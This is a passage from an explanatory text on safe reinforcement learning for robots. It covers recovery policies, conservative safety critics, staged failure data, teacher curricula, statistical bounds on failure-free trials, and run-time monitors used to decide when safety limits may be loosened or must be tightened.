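SQRL trains one policy both to earn rewards and to avoid danger, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues train a separate policy for each. The task policy learns only from the reward. When the critic's value for its proposed action exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy trained only to lower that value acts instead.

The task policy must also learn that its proposed action triggered the recovery, so the software records the outcome of each recovery action as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

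Before the robot began its task, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy on staged failures. In the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks with blocks, they guided a gripper towards its target and added random noise near the blocks so that it would knock some over.

| Simulated task | What the robot had to avoid | Offline records | Records of violations |
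|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Obstacles | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | Obstacles | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | Walls | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen through a camera | Walls | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting one block from a group | Toppling any block | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same, with a moving arm nearby | Toppling a block or touching the arm | 20,000 | 896 |

Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Across the six tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. In the two block tasks, it did so only when the recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics.

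A robot can score higher than another despite failing many more times. A robot with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 9.2, and one with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores 9.9. If each violation breaks something expensive, the first robot is clearly better.

In the first block task, skipping offline training on the early failure data hurt performance much more than stopping later updates to the critic and recovery policy. The robot still did well with 1,000 offline records instead of 20,000, but its performance dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000.

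The physical experiment used a da Vinci surgical robot, whose arms are expensive and delicate. Guided by images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its instrument tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The researchers first collected 6,000 records by steering the tip towards obstacles, and 649 of the records contained violations. In three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. It generally succeeded more often and had fewer violations than both alternatives, an unprotected learner and one that included the critic's estimate in its training objective.

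The violations had different causes in simulation and on the physical robot. In the first simulated block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed or started too late. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, because the critic had not detected the danger. A better recovery policy could help in simulation, but preventing the violations on the physical robot would require a better critic and probably better failure data.

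In another experiment with the surgical robot, the researchers replaced the obstacles with an invisible forbidden zone. The robot could commit a violation by entering the zone without hitting anything. A virtual boundary like this allows researchers to stage failures on real hardware with little risk of damage, but it provides no data on what happens on contact.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

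A critic is most likely to be wrong about actions for which it has little data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021, make it err towards caution. They train the critic to minimize

prediction error + α × (average risk of recorded actions − average risk of the policy's actions).

The second part lowers the estimated risk of actions in the records and raises it for actions that the current policy would choose. The two effects largely cancel out for actions common to both. Actions that the policy favours but the robot has rarely tried end up with exaggerated risk estimates, and a larger α exaggerates them more.

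Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in one update. With high probability, their theorem guarantees after every update that

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × A/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the failure rate that people accept, ζ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate with limited data, Δ is the amount of deliberate overestimation, and δ limits the change in the policy. A measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk in the worst state.

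With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and A at 0.001, the last term is 1.4, which is higher than any probability. The bound is then useful only if the overestimation offsets this term, which requires a Δ of about 0.014. Engineers would also have to know that the critic overestimates by that much.

Even a tight bound would allow failures. With χ at 3%, the value in the main experiments, 1,000 trials could include about 30 failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, total failures grow at most in proportion to √t. Collecting a hundred times as much data would then lead to at most about ten times as many failures.

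In five simulated tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The robots still failed quite often early on, even with χ set to zero, because the critic had not yet learned enough. After about 500 trials, the failure rate dropped below the chosen limit. Overestimation makes better use of failure data, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that a robot must still fail a few times if it learns about danger only from its own failures.

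### Why safe examples are not enough

To avoid collecting failures, engineers might train a robot only on safe, successful examples. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) show in *SAFER* that a model trained this way may still rate some unsafe actions as likely, because such models often handle unfamiliar data badly.

SAFER trains a model on labelled examples of safe and unsafe actions, raising the probability of the safe ones and lowering that of the unsafe ones. It also uses recent camera images to infer features of the scene that affect safety. A policy for a new task then chooses among the actions to which the model assigns high probability.

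Slack and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks in which an arm had to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. A scripted controller with added noise supplied a million steps of training data. The robot then practised six of the more complex tasks for 50,000 steps each.

SAFER had the fewest violations in all six tasks, with averages ranging from 7 to 1,707. It also succeeded most often, in 21% to 89% of attempts. PARROT, which learned only from good examples, averaged more violations than a robot learning from scratch in three of the tasks. In the worst case, it had 6,332, compared with 2,045 for the robot learning from scratch. That robot never completed the task, and may have had fewer violations partly because it seldom reached the container.

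The comparison leaves out the unsafe steps in SAFER's training data. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work well when no records of failure exist and engineers cannot simulate failures.

### When the first stage misses a danger

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first trained a safety policy in simulation to bring a machine back to a calm state, such as a pole standing upright on a nearly still cart. They could start each trial anywhere, so the policy practised recovering from many difficult positions. In the second stage, they aimed for no failures.

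In the second stage, another policy learned to reach various goal positions. At every step, critics estimated how long the safety policy would need to bring the robot back to a calm state and how close the robot would come to failure on the way. The software averaged the worst 10% of predictions and gave control to the safety policy if the result was too high.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated Skydio X2 drone. Neither can stop safely by doing nothing. The cart failed at most 27 times in each of 12 runs of 500,000 steps, and the drone failed at most 7 times in each of 9 runs of a million steps. Some runs had no failures. A standard learner without protection failed far more often.

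Protection reduced the cart's success rate from about 98% to 70%, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the ends of its track. Switching to the safety policy much earlier eliminated failures in every cart run, but the cart then reached very few of its goals. The drone was almost as successful with protection as without it.

The number of failures depended heavily on the first stage. For the cart, the researchers trained four safety policies with different random seeds and used each for three runs. One policy had no failures in any of its runs, while the worst had more than 25.

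All the cart's failures happened after the safety policy had taken over. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely just beforehand, a sign that they had little training on that situation. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the main cause of failures was too little first-stage training in some parts of the state space. They inferred this from the differing estimates and did not count how many failures came from those parts.

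Both stages used the same simulated machine, so inaccurate simulation cannot explain the failures. Safety training mainly needs to cover the failures that a robot's own policy would lead to. The new policy had different goals from the safety policy, so it led the cart into states where the safety policy had little training.

The first stage therefore has to expose the robot to the dangers of the second, including any that arise only because the robot is doing something new. For a physical robot, the first stage also has to reproduce the relevant physics. A critic trained on a cart with cold brakes can fail when the brakes heat up, even if its training data covered every speed and distance.

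Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest handing over control earlier when critics disagree and using the disagreement to find situations that need more practice. Both ideas are sensible, but critics trained on the same incomplete data can agree and still be wrong. The researchers also suggest training the safety policy further during the second stage. On a physical robot, this would mean learning from states where the policy is not yet reliable.

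### Teachers who step in and then withdraw

A teacher can also protect a robot during early training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with only knee and elbow guards.

The software teacher has a fixed set of rescues. Each rescue has trigger states, and when the learner enters one of them, the teacher moves the learner to a safe state. If a rescue's trigger states surround every failure state, the learner cannot fail while that rescue is active.

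The teacher also limits how often the learner may need rescuing. If people accept a failure rate of 5%, the teacher could allow failures in 1% of training trials and rescues in another 4%. A policy that meets both limits should fail at most 5% of the time without the teacher, even if every rescue becomes a failure.

In a simulated Moon landing, the learner had to land on a flat pad but could not sense its height above the rugged ground nearby. A narrow rescue boundary kept it close to the right path, and a wide one gave it more freedom. Ten learners trained with each method.

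| Protection during training | Average failures in training | Failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow boundary | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide boundary | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow boundary, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |

The narrow boundary prevented most crashes in training, but it also kept students away from situations they had to handle later. Widening the boundary partway through solved much of this problem. Even so, students from the best course failed about one landing in ten after the teacher withdrew, slightly more often than students who had crashed over a thousand times in training. Neither result would be acceptable for a real spacecraft.

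The kind of rescue also affects what the learner achieves. In a grid world with dangerous lakes, one rescue moved the learner back a single step. This helped it find the goal, but its progress stalled because it could recover from mistakes in a way that would be impossible later. Another rescue sent it back to the start, and it never explored far enough to reach the goal. The best course began with the one-step rescue and then switched to the one that returned the learner to the start. The teacher found this course by training 30 students, which would be expensive with physical robots. Turchetta and colleagues suggest learning the course in simulation and then using it with real robots. Their method does not create the rescues, so engineers still need a fallback that works in every state that triggers one.

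In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train the teacher, which they call a "guide", by trial and error in a controlled setting where unsafe actions are allowed. The guide gets no reward for any specific task, but it gets a bonus for moving further in each step, so it explores widely. A student then learns the real task, copying the guide more closely when the student's own behaviour is unsafe.

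In the more successful version, the student acts until its first unsafe interaction, and the guide then controls the rest of the trial. In three simulated navigation tasks, this kept average safety costs within the limit throughout the student's training. Waiting for an unsafe interaction before the guide steps in may be adequate if the robot brushes against a vase, but not if it hits a person.

People can also act as teachers. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a program learn to play Atari video games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. It prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous situations were easy to recognize. With more complex dangers, it reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them, and the program found situations the classifier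 misjudged.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would take too much human labour in harder environments. Dangerous attempts can be rare, and someone has to keep watching between them. If a classifier needs 1,000 examples of dangerous attempts and the robot makes one an hour, a person has to watch for 1,000 hours. With a physical robot, the person also has to react in time.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a safety critic could instead call a person when it detects danger. People would spend much less time watching the robot, but this would not have prevented the violations on their surgical robot, because the critic gave no warning of them.

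### Who bears the risk

Simulated failures harm nobody when they happen, but if the simulator leaves out a danger, people near the real robot are exposed to it later. With staged failures, the robot's owner pays for repairs, and any staff nearby take on some physical risk. Using incident records causes no further injury or damage, but people in those incidents may have been hurt, and they did not choose to provide training data.

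Published results can make learning look safer than it was overall. Yang, Simão and colleagues leave the guide's training out of their evaluation because it takes place in a controlled setting. They add that one guide can help with many later tasks. If a guide failed 1,000 times in training and then helped with 50 tasks, that would add 20 failures per task. Those failures hardly matter in simulation, but on physical robots they could cause a lot of damage. Engineers who compare methods should therefore count failures in both stages and note where each one happened.

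Collecting failure data in a safer setting can greatly reduce the harm, but safety limits and data still partly depend on each other. Engineers need evidence that the safer setting includes the dangers the robot will face later, and some of that evidence has to come from the real robot or its workplace. They need less of it if the safer setting changes only the consequences of failure, not its causes. A cart that practises against a padded wall has the same brakes, wheels and floor as it will have later, whereas a simulator has to reproduce all three.

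## Deciding whether a limit may be loosened or must be tightened

A stage of data collection ends when someone decides whether to loosen, keep or tighten the limits. That person often has not watched the trials, so the decision depends on what the team wrote down and on how much a run of trials without failures can prove.

### What a stage record should contain

The record should list the limits in force, the number of trials and the conditions they covered. It should also give the number of breaches (trials that reached a failure state) and near misses, and how often the safety filter intervened. Before the stage begins, the team should write down which events would make it return to tighter limits, because it is tempting to explain away a near miss after it happens.

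The table below shows an invented example in which an arm is learning to load plates into a rack, with nobody in reach. The team defines failure as a contact force above 100 N. It predicts the highest impact force with the formula from the kitchen example, F = v√(mk), using a moving mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. A near miss is a force above the prediction but no higher than 100 N.

| Entry | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
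|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Worst predicted force | 32 N | 63 N | 95 N |
| Conditions covered | Single plates, empty rack | Single plates, half-full rack | Stacks of plates, half-full rack |
| Trials with a fixed policy | 300 | 300 | 41 of a planned 300 |
| Highest measured force | 29 N | 58 N | 103 N |
| Breaches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Near misses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Actions changed by the filter | 31% | 9% | 8% |
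| Trigger for retreat | A breach or two near misses | A breach or two near misses | A breach or two near misses |
| Decision | Loosen | Loosen | Return to 0.20 m/s |

The third stage failed because a stack of plates added 1 kg to the moving mass, bringing it to 5 kg. With that mass, the formula gives 106 N at 0.30 m/s. The team had changed the load and the speed at the same time. If it had first tried the stacks at 0.20 m/s, the worst impact would have been about 71 N instead of the predicted 63 N, and the team could have discovered the error without a breach. With the corrected mass, a cap of 0.25 m/s would keep the worst impact at about 88 N.

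### What a run without failures proves

If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A team that accepts 300 clean trials as proof of a failure rate below 1% would therefore wrongly pass such a robot about once in 20 attempts, which is what 95% confidence means here.

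If n trials all run without a failure, they support a failure rate below roughly 3/n. With 200 clean trials, the bound is 1.5%. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives the same figure for events that never occurred in 200 simulated runs. At one trial a minute, the 300 clean trials needed to support a rate below 1% take five hours, while the 30,000 needed for a rate below 1 in 10,000 take about three weeks without a break.

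Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the use. An arm that makes 500 movements a day fails five times a day at that rate, and about once every 20 days at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To support a rate below 1%, the team would then need 473 trials in total with no more than that one failure.

### When trials count for less

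The formula assumes that trials are independent, but robot trials often resemble one another. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports 30 quadcopter test flights, five on each of six routes. Thirty independent trials without a failure would support a failure rate below 9.5%. If all five flights on a route always ended the same way, there would be only six independent results, and the bound would be 39%. The right bound for such a set of flights usually lies between these two figures. On one route, the estimated risk spiked in only one of the five flights, so the repeats were not identical.

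A team can make its trials more informative by varying starting positions, objects, temperature and lighting. If it is unsure how similar the trials were, it can count each group of similar trials as one trial, which gives a more cautious bound.

Clean trials are also weaker evidence when the policy changes between them. If a robot updates its policy after every 10 trials, 300 clean trials test 30 policies. The latest policy has only 10 clean trials, which support a failure rate below 26%. The earlier trials are still useful if the policies behave similarly, but the formula does not measure how much evidence they add. The simplest solution is to stop updating the policy at the end of a stage and count only the trials that follow. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) similarly uses 100 new runs in each round of policy updates to measure safety again.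 If all 100 are clean, they support a failure rate below 3%.

A fixed safety filter makes earlier trials more relevant, because they test the filter as well as the policy. But a new policy may take the robot to states where the filter is wrong. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) trained a filter on data from one policy and observed errors when a different combination of policies controlled a simulated car (*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*).

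The count of clean trials applies only to the limits and conditions of those trials, so it has to start again from zero at each new limit. In the plate example, 300 clean trials at 0.20 m/s were evidence of a low failure rate at that speed with single plates. The case for 0.30 m/s depended entirely on the force formula, which contained the wrong mass.

### Checking the evidence after every trial

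Teams can also misuse the formula by restarting the count after each failure. Suppose a robot fails 1% of the time and its team keeps testing until it gets 300 clean trials in a row, up to 600 trials in total. The robot then has about a 20% chance of passing, compared with 4.9% if the team ran a single set of 300 trials. Restarting is reasonable if the team has fixed the cause of the failure, but the record should show every restart.

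Trakas and colleagues use a test that stays valid no matter how often engineers check the results. It produces an *e-value*, a running measure of evidence that the risk is below a chosen level. In their example, a robot sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than its model predicted, and the engineers want evidence that this happens less than 10% of the time. The e-value starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 1.05 after each step without such an error and by 0.55 after each step with one. If the risk were always at least 10%, the chance of the e-value ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%.

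Reaching 20 takes 62 clean steps in a row, whereas a test with a fixed number of independent trials would need only 29. But about 12 further clean steps make up for an error, so the engineers don't have to start again. The steps also need not be independent.

However, reaching 20 supports only the claim that the risk was below 10% at some point during the test, and the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues therefore require a bound on how much the risk can increase when the robot's state, its actions or the disturbances change. If the software certifies a risk of 25% and the permitted risk is 30%, the certificate remains usable only while the possible increase is at most 5 percentage points. Otherwise, the robot needs another valid certificate or must return to its original, cautious margin.

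In a test of this method, a simulated robot drove through a maze. Its safety filter began with a margin large enough to cover any model error and reduced it as certificates arrived. In one setting, the average margin fell by 48%, and the average time to complete the task fell from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The risk stayed within the permitted 30% in all 200 runs. Two methods that control only the long-run average of errors exceeded that limit at some point in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs.

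A permitted risk of 30% per step is very loose, though. In the same setting, the paper's bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate. The real chance may be much lower, because an error does not always take the robot out of the safe set, but the guarantee is too weak to justify approving a run with people nearby.

### What a model adds and what it assumes

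A trial count can show that failures are rare, but not that they are impossible. Engineers can sometimes rule out failures if they also make assumptions about how the robot behaves between the tested points.

In *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2023) compute a controller from one set of data and test it on a second, independent set. They assume that the safety condition changes at no more than a known rate, so if it fails badly at one point, it also fails throughout a surrounding region, which random samples should eventually hit.

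Suppose the region has a radius of 0.1 in a space that measures 1 along every side. In two dimensions, a random sample has at least a 0.8% chance of landing in the region, even if the region is centred on a corner, and about 380 clean samples rule it out with 95% confidence. In six dimensions, that minimum chance drops to 8 in 100 million, and the number of samples rises to about 37 million. The paper's method needs fewer samples because it also uses information from the first set of data, but the number still grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. The method also assumes that engineers can start the system in any state and apply any action. That is reasonable for the paper's example of controlling a room's temperature, but not for a robot that could fall.

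Other guarantees put a confidence bound around a learned model. In Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, the true error of the engineers' original model lies within βσ of the learned correction with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ is the learned model's uncertainty and

β = √(2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)).

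N is the number of data points, η is an assumed bound on the norm of the unknown function, and κ measures how much the data can reveal about that function. When N is 99, δ is 5%, and η and κ are both 1, β is about 363. A range of 363 standard deviations on either side would usually prevent the robot from doing anything, which helps explain why engineers often use a multiplier of 2 instead.

Anyone who relies on such a theorem to approve a stage should therefore ask which multiplier the software actually used, and what supports the assumed bounds on the norm and on measurement noise.

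### Signs that a limit is too tight

Overly tight limits seldom cause an incident, so a team can easily keep them too long. A safety filter that intervenes constantly is one sign that limits are too tight, though the policy may be causing the interventions instead. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), for example, a quadrotor started learning in mid-air with an untrained controller. It dropped at once, and the safety controller applied full thrust to stop it from hitting the floor.

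For a few seconds early in the flight, the safety controller kept overriding the drone's learning controller. This slowed learning, because data from the overrides showed little about what the learner's own commands would do. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the intended path, with overrides only during steep descents. The drone never crashed. Loosening the limits in the first seconds would have been a mistake, because the overrides were happening because the learner was still untrained.

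To find out why a limit is blocking actions, a team can replay those actions in its best current model. If most of them would have been safe even under pessimistic assumptions, the limit is probably too tight. If not, the policy needs more training in simulation, or a better starting point, before it runs on the robot again.

Data that cluster at a limit are another sign that it may be possible to loosen it. In the first stage of the plate example, the filter slowed 31% of actions, so many of the arm's movements would have been at the speed cap. The team should compare the measured results with the assumptions behind the limit. If the results are consistently better than assumed, the team can recalculate the limit from the measurements and raise it by a small step. Clustering alone does not justify a higher limit, because a policy that earns more reward by going faster will keep reaching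 the cap even after it is raised.

Learning can also stall, where the policy stops improving and the model's uncertainty stops falling. If automatic expansion has reached equilibrium, the team needs new information from outside the learning loop rather than more trials.

In the extreme case, the robot has no permitted action left. *CoCoNav* (2026), on robots moving through crowds, notes that large error bounds can make a planning problem impossible to solve. Its robot brakes if neither its normal plan nor its backup plan passes the safety check. When a robot brakes often, the team should check whether its predictions are actually poor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an uncertainty score that rises in every visually unusual scene may cause too many interventions in normal use. If the score has this problem, the team should improve it before changing the limit.

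### Signs that a limit is too loose

After a near miss, the team should immediately stop, return to the last limits that worked and find the cause before continuing. It should not average near misses into a low overall rate, because several with the same cause can show where the next failure will happen.

Observations outside the predicted range can reveal a problem earlier. If a model gives 95% ranges, about 5 in 100 independent observations should fall outside them. If 12 or more do, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, the team should tighten the limit or widen the ranges, and check whether those observations come from particular conditions.

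*Towards Safe World Models* points out that predictions can be well calibrated overall but wrong in rare, dangerous cases. Suppose an arm makes 950 predictions in open space and 50 just before contact. If 19 of the first group and 30 of the second are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.9%, close to the 5% expected for 95% ranges, but 60% of the predictions before contact are wrong. The stage record should therefore report errors separately for the conditions in which a failure would do the most harm.

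The third sign is that trials end safely for reasons the safety case does not include. For example, a plate slips from the gripper but lands in the rack, or a cart brakes late and stops in time only because its brakes happen to be strong. The team should count these as near misses and find out why the filter allowed them.

*FastBridge* (2026) describes four quadrotor flights that all avoided obstacles. The safety filter's model assumed that the motors carried out each command immediately, but the flights revealed a delay of 80 ms, in which a drone flying at 5 m/s travels 40 cm. Four flights without a collision support only the claim that the failure rate is below 53%, so discovering the delay was more useful than the lack of collisions. *FastBridge* suggests treating the delay and other motor errors as a bounded disturbance, so that the guarantee could extend to the physical drone.

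### A quadrotor that checked its model in flight

The other two experiments by Fisac and colleagues concerned limits that turn out to be wrong during a flight. Their software used reachability analysis to compute a safe set of heights and vertical speeds for the drone, between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The calculation allowed for an unknown extra acceleration, such as from airflow, within an assumed range. In flight, the software compared the measured acceleration with its model and estimated the probability that the extra acceleration was still within this range.

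Suppose the range is ±1.5 m/s², the best estimate starts at zero, and the initial confidence that the true value lies within the range is 95%. If new measurements move the best estimate to 1 m/s² and the uncertainty stays the same, confidence drops to about 74%. When confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the drone is still well inside its computed safe set. The learner regains control once confidence recovers.

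In the second experiment, the drone began with a cautious range of ±1.5 m/s² and followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. After 10 seconds, the software computed a new range and a new safe set from the data collected so far. It had too little data, and the new set was too large. The drone soon measured accelerations close to the edge of the new range, so the safety controller repeatedly kept it away from the ground. The software then used 20 seconds of data to compute a third set, between the first two in size. The drone resumed its path, and low confidence caused no further interventions.

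Loosening a limit with too little data was not disastrous because a separate check could reverse the decision within seconds. A team that loosens limits by hand could do the same by keeping the old limits loaded and switching back to them automatically when measurements don't match the model.

In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. It blew at a smaller quadrotor from the side and slightly upwards, and its effect was stronger near the ground. Without the model check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, although its safe set allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². With the check, the drone detected the disagreement, moved away and avoided the affected area for the rest of the flight.

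The fan was a fairly favourable test because its effect grew as the drone descended, which gave some warning. A sudden gust close to the floor might leave no time to react. The version of the check used in these flights guarantees safety only locally. Fisac and colleagues describe a stronger version that considers whole boundaries of the safe set, but it takes much more computation.

### Newer run-time checks

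Recent methods apply the same idea to learned filters. Huriot and colleagues' filter compares its safety estimate for an action with an updated estimate one step later. If the first estimates overestimate safety too often, the filter requires a larger margin before it lets the task policy act. When the estimates are accurate, the margin shrinks again.

In a simulated driving task with camera images, a filter with a fixed threshold allowed an average of 140 unsafe steps out of 1,000. The strictest adaptive version allowed 20, but the car reached an average of 0.80 goals, down from 1.16. The learned safety function also determined which steps counted as unsafe. If it makes the same mistake before and after an action, its two estimates agree and the check does not detect the error.

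The guarantee covers only the long-run average. If the target error rate and the starting value of the adjustable rate are both 20%, and the adjustment speed is taken from another of their experiments, up to 37% of the first 100 estimates could be wrong. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) also provides a long-run guarantee, for a simulated quadcopter that keeps updating its model of the dynamics in flight. Neither guarantee would be enough to approve a stage in which the first error could injure someone.

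*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies a run-time check to flight testing, where pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. The paper describes earlier approaches to expanding the range of conditions in which an aircraft may fly. One uses simulations with varied aircraft properties to find a safe operating region. Another estimates the aircraft's response during the flight and aborts the test if the estimate leaves a range that engineers set in advance.

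One monitor predicts an aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compares it with simulated flights that became unsafe. The pilot sees a risk score and aborts the manoeuvre if the score passes a threshold. Engineers choose the maximum share of dangerous flights that the monitor may miss, and in simulated tests its miss rate stayed within that limit. With the 50 unsafe flights used to set the threshold, the lowest miss rate the monitor can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%, unless it always raises an alarm.

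This guarantee holds only if the real aircraft resembles those in the simulations. A warning of 0.25 seconds is also close to the time a person needs to react, so a pilot might not be able to abort before the aircraft passes its limit. A team that relies on a person to stop a robot should set its threshold so that the warning comes early enough for the person to react and the robot to stop.
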